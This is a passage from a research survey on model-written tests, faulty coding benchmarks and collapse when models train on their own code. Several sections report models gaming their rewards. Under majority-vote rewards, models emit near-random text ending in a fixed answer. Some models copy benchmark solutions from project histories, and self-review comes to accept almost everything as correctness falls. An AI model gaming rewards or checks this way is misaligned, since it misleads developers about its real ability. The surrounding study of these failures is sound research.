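HardTests had the best precision on programs from both models, but its precision on human programs was slightly below TACO's. It accepted far more of the correct human programs than TACO did, so it was still the better choice for anyone who wanted to avoid rejecting correct programs. A study that used only model programs would have found a clear improvement in both precision and the share of correct programs accepted, and would have missed this trade-off.

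HardTests attributes the larger gains on model-written programs to slow code. Programs that exceeded the time limit made up 30.0% of wrong model programs but only 14.9% of wrong human ones, and the paper's tests include more large inputs that catch them. The human programs came from a different set of problems, which may explain some of the difference.

The precision figures in different rows are not comparable, because precision also depends on how many of the programs are correct. In the notation used for scores,

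$$\text{precision} = \frac{ca}{ca + (1-c)(1-d)}.$$

Suppose a set of tests accepts 95% of correct programs and catches 90% of wrong ones. If half of the programs are correct, its precision is 90%. If only 5% are correct, its precision falls to 33%, although the tests are just as good. Precision was therefore low on the small Qwen model's programs partly because few of them were correct. This doesn't affect comparisons between collections within a row, because all three were run on programs from the same source.

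Inputs designed to break bad solutions made the tests much more precise on programs from the small Qwen model. Tests with only the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly had a precision of 42.4%. Adding random generators raised it to 64.7%, and adding the inputs aimed at bad solutions raised it to 79.2%. Recall fell by less than one percentage point in total. Asking a model to imagine wrong solutions can therefore supply some of what SAGA gets from real ones, but these figures show this only for a model's mistakes. On human programs, adding the inputs aimed at bad solutions raised precision by only 2.3 points.

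He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 5,000 problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each program that passed every test. They then evaluated it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Reinforcement learning with TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Reinforcement learning with HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

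The gain in pass@1 over the untrained model amounts to one problem out of 105, which is too small to mean much. The gain in pass@10 amounts to about nine problems and is more convincing, but it comes from one small model.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the same model on 5,000 of its own answers, one per problem. Pass@1 was 36.00% after training on answers that passed HardTests, 34.00% with answers that failed, and 32.75% with a random selection. All three results were below the model's 38.48% before this training. Training on the answers that passed did raise pass@10, to 60.00%.

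### Marking beginners' coursework

*Automating Autograding* (Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny, 2024) found that model-made tests did well at catching students' mistakes. The study used 26 C programming problems from an introductory course at the University of Auckland. The researchers gave GPT-4 each problem and the instructor's solution, and it listed special cases and wrote tests for them, along with about 100 random tests where possible. They first had it produce the expected outputs as well, but some were wrong even when it claimed to have run the instructor's solution, so they ran the solution themselves to get the outputs.

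Of 26,787 student programs that compiled, 86.7% received the same verdict from GPT-4's tests and the instructors' tests. The researchers examined all 3,568 disagreements by hand. They set aside 1,051 that came from ambiguous instructions or from programs with unpredictable behaviour, which left these results:

| | GPT-4's tests | Instructors' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs accepted | 23 of 8,595 (0.3%) | 1,260 of 8,595 (14.7%) |
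| Correct programs rejected | 1,234 of 17,141 (7.2%) | 0 of 17,141 |

The errors were concentrated in a few problems. In one, students had to reverse the digits of a number, and the instructor's tests accepted 789 programs that failed on inputs such as 0 or 1,000. These made up nearly two-thirds of the wrong programs that instructors' tests accepted. Almost all of GPT-4's false rejections came from two problems where it had written tests with invalid inputs. One problem guaranteed that the start position would never come after the end position, but GPT-4 wrote a test where it did.

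Correct programs can behave differently on an invalid input. The test treats the output of the instructor's solution as the expected one, so a correct program fails unless it happens to produce the same output. A reference solution protects against wrong expected outputs for valid inputs, but someone still has to check that the inputs are valid.

These results are compatible with Ma and colleagues' finding that model-made tests often miss human mistakes. Beginners' problems have fewer special cases, and 100 random inputs can expose most faults in a function that reverses digits, whereas a contest program may fail only on one unusual arrangement of a huge input. The comparison with instructors also partly reflects the number of tests, since the instructor had written only six for a problem about comparing two words.

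The true error rates may be higher for both sets of tests. Alkafaween and colleagues examined only the programs on which the two sets disagreed, so a wrong program that passed both counts as correct, and a correct program that failed both counts as wrong. Checking a random sample of the rest would show how often this happens.

### When human tests accept wrong programs

Tests written by people can miss models' mistakes. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, asked GPT-4o and two smaller models to reproduce 212 changes to eight open-source projects. Most were small bug fixes, typically four lines long. The models received the developers' description of the change, the function's name and the file containing it. The researchers ran the projects' own tests on the results where they could, and two doctoral students then checked every change by hand.

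For GPT-4o, 124 changes passed the tests. Comparing the number of passes in each project with the number of changes the students judged correct shows that at least 69 of those 124 were wrong:

| Project | GPT-4o changes that passed the tests | All GPT-4o changes judged correct | Passing changes that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 56 | 10 | at least 46 |
| wolfSSL | 17 | 3 | at least 14 |
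| Collections-C | 16 | 12 | at least 4 |
| jansson | 15 | 12 | at least 3 |
| libhl | 13 | 11 | at least 2 |
| Bison | 5 | 10 | 0 or more |
| packcc | 2 | 2 | 0 or more |

FFmpeg, a large program for processing audio and video, accounts for most of them. All 56 changes that the researchers could test there passed, so the tests did not distinguish right changes from wrong ones.

Chong and colleagues explain that developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. The existing tests check that the rest of the program still works, so unchanged code will pass them. GPT-4o returned the original code unchanged in 15 of the 212 cases. Human developers rarely submit a fix that changes nothing, so they had little reason to write tests that would catch one.

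Running the tests on the original code would have revealed the weakness. If the buggy program already passes the tests, they can't show that a later change fixed the bug. Tao and colleagues' ExecCritic applies the same check to model-written tests by requiring them to fail before the repair.

GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer models would probably get more of these changes right. Fewer wrong changes would then pass the tests, but the tests would be no better at catching them.

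### When human tests reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified avoids missing tests by choosing repairs for which the developers wrote tests. But a test written for one developer's repair may require details missing from the problem report. Chong and colleagues describe a function that is documented to return 0 when its input has the wrong type, but the developer's version returns −1. A test based on that version would reject any program that followed the documentation.

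In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions, which is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and faulty tests may explain part of the slowdown.

The audit examined problems that models tended to fail. It was not designed to find tests that accept wrong programs, which would usually appear among the problems that models pass. The 16% is therefore a minimum for tests that are too strict and cannot be used to estimate how many are too lenient.

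OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes an automated process that flagged likely faults by examining models' attempts and why they failed. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict and others too vague or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class name the original developer chose.

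Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It might have guessed the missing details or reproduced the original repair from its training data. The Decoder also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

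The audits also suggest another reading of Tao and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-5.6 gained far more from the official tests than from its own. If some official tests check for details that the instructions leave out, no test writer could have known to include them, but the model could learn them by seeing the official tests fail. Part of the gain from the official tests may therefore come from learning these missing details rather than from writing better programs.

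Researchers can check tests by running them on programs already known to be right or wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) does this for programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. In one task, the agent could look up a customer's past disputes, but a model-written checker left that action off its list of permitted actions, so it would have failed an agent for using it. Researchers can expose such a mistake by trying the checker on several different correct attempts, but not by trying it only on wrong ones.

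The known cases need checking too. A change meant to break a correct solution may leave it working, and the benchmark's original checker may be faulty. *VerifierBench* therefore runs the original checker on every case and compares its verdict with the label. A mismatch doesn't show whether the label or the checker is wrong, just as different answers from two programs don't show which program is wrong.

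## What happens when a model is trained on its own solutions and tests

A faulty test in a benchmark distorts a score. If developers also use that test to choose training data, it affects the next model, which then writes the next round of programs and tests. A mistake that the programs and tests share can therefore grow with each round, and the model's work can drift further from human work.

### The training loop

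Methods differ in detail, but most repeat these steps:

1. The model writes several programs for each problem.
2. The same model writes tests for those problems.
3. A computer runs the programs on the tests.
4. Developers train the model on the programs that passed, and often on the tests too. With reinforcement learning, they reward the model for each pass instead.
5. The updated model starts the next round.

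Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe a round of this loop as a change in probabilities. If the model writes program $c$ with probability $p(c)$ and the filter accepts it with probability $r(c)$, the next model writes it with probability

$$p'(c) = \frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,r(c')}.$$

This assumes that the trained model writes each program exactly as often as it appears among the accepted programs. Filtering then changes what the model writes only if the filter accepts some programs more often than others.

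### When a shared misreading spreads

Suppose the problem is to count the integers from $a$ to $b$, and a share $x$ of the model's programs print $b - a$ because they don't account for the words "including both ends". The same share of its tests expect $b - a$, and all the other programs and tests are correct. Developers pair each program with a random test and train the model on every pair in which the program passes.

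A wrong program passes only wrong tests, so pairs that agree on the wrong answer make up $x^2$ of the total. Pairs that agree on the right answer make up $(1-x)^2$. The wrong share in the next round is therefore

$$x' = \frac{x^2}{x^2 + (1-x)^2}.$$

| Round | Wrong share, starting at 60% | Wrong share, starting at 40% | Pairs that agree, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 52% |
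| 1 | 69% | 31% | 57% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 72% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 93% |

Each round squares the ratio of wrong programs to right ones, so a misreading spreads if it starts in more than half of the programs and dies out if it starts in fewer. The pass rate, which is the share of solution-test pairs that agree, rises the same way in both cases. Developers who watched only the pass rate couldn't tell whether the model was moving toward the right answer or the misreading.

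The average score can also rise while the model gets worse at some problems. Suppose that at first 20% of the model's solutions are wrong on 80 problems, and 70% are wrong on another 20. The model is right 70% of the time overall, and after three rounds of training it is right 80% of the time. But it now almost never solves the 20 harder problems. The chance that at least one of ten sampled solutions is right, averaged over all 100 problems, falls from 99% to 80%.

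This simplified model allows only one wrong reading per problem and assumes that what the language model learns on one problem has no effect on the others. Wrong programs usually contain various mistakes, and a wrong test will reject many of them, so the real threshold is less strict than 50%.

### What tests from outside the model change

Now suppose that a share $e$ of the tests come from outside the model and are right. A wrong program passes a random test with probability $(1-e)x$, and a right program passes with probability $1 - (1-e)x$. If developers train on all the pairs that agree, the misreading shrinks whenever

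$$(1-e)\,x < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

When the wrong share is 60%, slightly more than one test in six needs to come from outside. When it reaches 96%, nearly half do. Outside tests can therefore make up a much smaller share of the total if they are added early, before the model gives the wrong answer almost every time.

If every program also has to pass a correct outside test, the programs that print $b - a$ disappear in one round, but other mistakes may survive. Suppose that 50% of programs are right, 40% print $b - a$ and 10% overflow 32-bit integers. The test "3 and 7, expect 5" removes the 40%, so 83% of the remaining programs are right and 17% overflow. The model has improved, but the overflow, which this test can't catch, has become more common.

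### How correct methods disappear by chance

Tests can't protect the variety of correct programs, because programs that use different correct methods all pass. Suppose that each round trains the model on $N$ correct solutions to a problem, drawn at random from what the previous model wrote. Define variety as the chance that two randomly chosen solutions use different methods. Two draws from the new model copy the same one of the $N$ solutions with probability $1/N$, and otherwise they are as varied as before. The expected variety after a round is therefore

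$$V' = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) V.$$

With $N = 20$, about 36% of the original variety remains after 20 rounds. If 70% of solutions to the counting problem used the formula and 30% used a loop, variety would fall from 0.42 to about 0.15 on average. In some runs one method would disappear, and it could not come back without new solutions from elsewhere.

Mixing in human solutions limits the loss of variety. If each of the 20 solutions has a 10% chance of coming from the original human collection, expected variety levels off at about 78% of its starting value. Keeping all the old data preserves even more variety in this calculation. If developers start with 20 human solutions, add 20 new ones each round and never discard any, the collection keeps about 97% of its variety however long the process runs.

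These figures are also simplified. A real model applies patterns from one problem to another, so the effective number of solutions may be much larger than 20, and variety may disappear much more slowly. With 5,000 solutions, 20 rounds would remove only about 0.4% of the variety.

### Model collapse and keeping real data

*Model collapse* is researchers' term for severe damage to a model from repeated training on generated data. Song and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, for the finding that errors accumulate, rare kinds of output disappear, and the model drifts away from the original data.

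"Model collapse" has no single definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when a model's error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model can improve every round and still collapse, if natural data would have improved it much more. People who disagree about whether self-training causes collapse may therefore just be defining the term differently.

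*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. This fits the calculation above, where keeping every old solution preserved most of the variety.

Accumulation can add so much synthetic data that the final model does worse than one trained only on real data, according to evidence cited in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the main influences on the outcome as the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data that remains and how the size of the training set changes. Accumulation also can't correct a shared misreading that already affects most pairs. It only slows the spread of the misreading, because the old pairs dilute the new ones.

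Most of this work concerns text, images or statistical models. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) tested ten generations of models on code, each trained on the output of the one before. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a model finds text hard to predict. Its variance grew with each generation, which they interpreted as a sign of instability and accumulating errors. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a program works, and a correct but unusual program can have high perplexity.

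### Filters that weaken along with the model

Song and colleagues compared three ways of choosing code for the next round of training: no filter, a fixed filter outside the model, and the model's own judgement. They selected 5,000 samples in each round. Most experiments used SantaCoder, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, and others used StarCoder2, Qwen2.5-Coder and Code Llama.

Every version ended below its starting point. The outside filters kept more of the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. The model's own judgement could look good at first but later stopped distinguishing good code from bad. In the clearest case, the model judged whether its own programs were acceptable, and its acceptance scores rose while the share of correct programs fell.

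The formula for $p'(c)$ shows why this failure occurs. If the model comes to accept nearly everything it writes, $r(c)$ is almost the same for every program, so the filter barely changes the proportions and training has nearly the same effect as it would without a filter.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model, but their results only partly support this. The outside filters they describe test whether code compiles and meets quality rules, and a program that prints $b - a$ would pass both. The experiments show that a model's self-review can fail and that weak outside checks don't prevent a decline, but not what would happen with outside tests that had correct expected outputs.

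Accurate filters can also reduce variety if they are too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) argues that a perfect verifier could stabilise repeated training, but that organisations with little data tend to select outputs that resemble their existing data. This removes the variety that later rounds of training need.

*Beneath the Diff* (2026) found a similar narrowing in automated research, where a model repeatedly edits machine-learning code and an executable measure scores the result. The edits looked different but relied on fewer and fewer underlying ideas, and the gains carried over less well to data outside the loop. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the narrowing continued to increase. The result shows that an external score doesn't guarantee a variety of methods, although repeatedly editing code differs from retraining a model on it.

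### Sol-Ver: training on pairs that agree

Sol-Ver is the method closest to the simplified loop. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in *Learning to Solve and Verify*. The model wrote 103,280 programming problems inspired by snippets of open-source code, then wrote programs and tests for them. It worked out each test's expected output by reasoning step by step from the problem and the input, then taking a majority vote over several attempts. If at least one program passed all the tests for a problem, the researchers treated that program and the tests as correct.

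They trained the model in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate the programs and tests that agreed. In the second, it learned to prefer them to rejected alternatives, such as programs that failed the tests. The researchers repeated the whole process for three rounds and measured progress with the official tests of two benchmarks:

| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
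| MBPP: programs that passed | 38.6% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| MBPP: right expected outputs | 42.7% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| MBPP: wrong programs accepted by the model's tests | 12.8% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| LiveCodeBench: programs that passed | 18.2% | 26.0% | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| LiveCodeBench: right expected outputs | 20.1% | 37.1% | 40.7% | 41.5% |
| LiveCodeBench: wrong programs accepted by the model's tests | 20.8% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 18.6% |

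The model improved without any human solutions or tests for the new problems, so a loop that relies on agreement can work. One test checked the number of whole minutes in 3,781 seconds. Its expected output was 3 after the first round, 61 after the second and 63, the right answer, after the third.

The first round produced 7.7 of the 9.0 percentage points gained in code on LiveCodeBench. Some of that gain may come from the model learning the required format better rather than programming better. Three rounds are too few to show whether the scores would eventually level off or fall.

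On LiveCodeBench, the share of correct expected outputs doubled, but the model's tests still accepted nearly as many wrong programs as before. Correcting an expected output stops a test from rejecting correct programs, but it doesn't make a weak input better at exposing bugs. The wrong programs came from Llama 3.1 8B itself, so the figures don't show whether the tests became better at catching human mistakes.

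In the first round, only 45% of the problems had a program that passed all its tests. The training data therefore left out more than half of the problems, presumably including many where the model most needed help. Adding programs that passed only some of their tests roughly doubled the number of training examples, from 12,525 to 25,525, but the score on MBPP fell to 36.0%, below that of the untrained model.

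Earlier versions of the model were a poor source of independent checks. Requiring programs to agree with tests from both the first and second rounds, rather than the second alone, raised accuracy only from 51.01% to 51.12% on MBPP and from 40.65% to 40.68% on LiveCodeBench.

### CURE: rewards that rest on outside tests

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a related method in which a model also learns to write programs and tests together. CURE needs no reference solutions, but each of its 4,500 training problems comes with tests that the researchers treat as correct. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem.

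The rewards depend on the supplied tests:

- A program earns more for each supplied test it passes.
- A model-written test that accepts every correct program earns a point for each wrong program it rejects.
- A model-written test that rejects any correct program loses a point for each wrong program it accepts.

Here, a program is correct if it passes all the supplied tests. If the model were rewarded only when its tests accept correct programs, it could learn to write tests that accept every program.

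Wang, Yang and colleagues also work out when a model's own tests can identify the better program. They use three of the rates from B4: the share of tests that are right ($p_u$) and the chances that a wrong program passes a right test ($p_{01}$) or a wrong one ($p_{00}$). Correct programs pass all right tests and no wrong ones. As the number of independent tests grows, a correct program almost always passes more of them than a wrong program if and only if

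$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00} > 0.$$

The quantity $\mu$ is the difference between the pass rates of correct and wrong programs. For the counting problem with a shared misreading, $p_u$ is $1 - x$, $p_{01}$ is 0 and $p_{00}$ is 1, so $\mu$ equals $1 - 2x$. It reaches zero when the wrong share is 50%, the same threshold as before.

In one experiment, $p_{01}$ was 36.5% and $p_{00}$ was only 9.1%. At those rates, $\mu$ is positive if more than about one test in eight is right. This helps explain why self-written tests can be useful even when many are wrong. But these rates are averages, and $p_{00}$ can be close to 1 on problems that the model tends to misread in the same way.

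CURE raised the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models' tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points over five benchmarks, and the share of problems the models solved at the first attempt by 5.3 points. CURE used supplied tests throughout to determine which programs were correct, so these results don't show that training works with only a model's own solutions and tests.

Wang, Yang and colleagues then took a test writer they had already trained with CURE and used its tests to reward a different model, Qwen2.5-14B. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from training with correct tests. The second model needed no supplied tests, but it benefited from them indirectly because the test writer had been trained with them. The test writer didn't change as the second model learned, so the two couldn't adapt to each other.

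A later method, *Code-A1* (2026), trains one model to write code and another to write tests, with the two as adversaries.

### Problems that a model sets itself

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes Absolute Zero, a 2025 method in which a model invents coding problems of suitable difficulty and learns from solving them. A computer runs the code to check the solutions. Running a program reliably shows what it does, so the check catches the model's mistakes about the output. But it doesn't show whether the program does what a description in ordinary language requires. For example, a program that prints $b - a$ gives 4 for the inputs 3 and 7 every time, whether or not the description calls for subtraction.

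Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, use a stricter check called formal verification, where software proves that a program meets a precise specification for every permitted input. They describe rewards from ordinary tests as brittle and prone to spreading errors. Their model writes new problems, trains on its verified solutions and writes harder problems as it improves. On three benchmarks, it solved up to 9.6 times as many problems on the first attempt as the comparison methods. Removing either formal verification or the difficulty adjustment eliminated much of the benefit.

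Formal verification removes the problem of weak test inputs, because the proof covers every input, but it can't detect a mistake in the specification. If a model turned "including both ends" into a specification that left out $b$, the verifier could prove that a wrong program was correct.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Some methods use no tests and instead reward each answer that matches the model's most common answer to the same problem. Shafayat and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave 32 answers to each problem.

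At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On three sets of training problems, accuracy on separate test problems roughly doubled at its peak. For two of the sets, that peak matched the one reached by training with the correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. With majority rewards, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed just as the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to produce almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training continued for longer.

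*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority rewards drive the probability of the most likely answer to a problem towards 1, whether or not it is right. A model can earn the same reward more easily by giving the same answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows this in Qwen2.5-3B after training on science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model worked out the correct 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and received the full reward both times.

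A coding loop could fail in a similar way. If most tests expect "true", a program that always returns "true" will pass those tests. Lin and colleagues noticed this risk in Sol-Ver, so they chose tests with varied expected outputs.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *Stopping early.* Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so correct answers to just 1% of the training problems were enough to choose a good stopping point.
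- *Fixing the answers in advance.* The researchers took majority answers from the original model and didn't update them. Training was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy.
- *Using easier problems.* They kept the third of the problems on which the model agreed with itself most often. This delayed the collapse, and accuracy reached about the level of training on the full set with correct answers.

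Fixed answers stop the model from changing its own target, but they can't correct a mistake that most of the original model's answers share. Choosing problems with high agreement helps if the majority is usually right on them, though it also excludes the problems where the model has the most to learn.

Researchers still disagree about when majority rewards work. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that they can sometimes replace verification and tries to explain when. It also notes that some reported gains may come from meaningless rewards or from test problems that were in the training data, so an early rise in scores does not prove that the model learned anything from the votes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a safeguard that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority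 takes hold. The survey warns that such rewards still depend on the model's own answers and do not independently guarantee that those answers are right.

### InverseCoder: better agreement and better scores

Agreement and correctness can also improve together. *InverseCoder* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained open models on about 110,000 instructions and answers written by GPT-4. Each model then wrote ten descriptions of each piece of code in that collection, and *InverseCoder* kept the one that the model rated most likely to match the code. About 90,000 of these new pairs were added to the original data, and the base model was trained again on the combined set.

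They also measured *round-trip agreement*, the kind of consistency that Min and colleagues studied: how often a program behaves like a second one that the model writes from its own description of the first. Here are the results for two models, with the larger test sets of each benchmark:

| | CodeLlama 7B: before, after | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ score | 68.9%, 72.0% | 73.2%, 76.8% |
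| MBPP+ score | 59.3%, 60.1% | 67.5%, 69.0% |
| Round-trip agreement on MBPP+ | 65.6%, 73.5% | 69.7%, 75.3% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores may have improved because training narrowed the gap between how well the models describe code and how well they write it. Before the extra training, the models were better at describing code than writing it. When GPT-4 turned the CodeLlama model's descriptions back into code, 74.3% of the results were correct, compared with 62.4% of the programs the model wrote itself. The method therefore used the model's skill at describing code to produce data for training it to write code.

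However, the code came from GPT-4, so the model was trained only partly on its own output. When the CodeLlama model wrote new code from its own descriptions, its HumanEval+ score was 68.9%, the same as before the extra training, and its MBPP+ score fell to 57.7%. Another version, in which the model first wrote more complex code and then described it, scored 68.3% on HumanEval+ and 62.2% on MBPP+. Using five of the model's descriptions for each piece of code instead of one lowered the MBPP+ score from 60.1% to 53.4%.

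Repeating the whole method brought no significant improvement, though the MBPP+ score rose slightly, from 60.1% to 60.6%. This result is better evidence of a limit on the gains than of a decline, although Wu and colleagues call it a confirmation of model collapse.

### When a model's own solutions are better training data

According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), earlier studies, including one by Feng and colleagues, found that verified synthetic data can work much better for training than unverified data, and in some settings better than a full set of human-written data.

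Training on its own solutions may help a model for several reasons. The model can produce many solutions to a problem that has only one recorded human solution. Filtering those solutions may remove the kinds of mistakes that remain in human ones. The model may also learn more easily from solutions written in its own style. None of these benefits requires the solutions to resemble human ones, so training can make the model's programs more reliable but less like those people write.

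Whether a model benefits from this training depends on the filter and the training method. In He and colleagues' experiment, training Qwen3-4B to imitate its own answers lowered its pass@1, even when the answers had passed HardTests. Sol-Ver's results show that imitation followed by training on preferences can help. The two experiments used different models, problems and tests, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

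### Distance from people over several rounds

None of these experiments compared a model's programs or tests with a fixed set of human-written ones after each round, and no published study appears to have done so for code. Lin and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all used benchmark scores, which measure how many programs are correct but not whether the remaining mistakes, or the methods in correct programs, became more or less like human ones.

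Shafayat and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the trained model's probability distribution differed from the original model's. The divergence rose sharply when accuracy collapsed. But a model can also move away from the original as it becomes more like people. For example, if people solve a problem 90% of the time and the original model solves it 60% of the time, training that raises the model's rate to 90% moves it further from the original model and closer to people.

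For ordinary prose, *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) comes closer to the missing measurement. It examines how repeated training affects a model's performance on tasks, the quality of its text and how similar that text is to human text.
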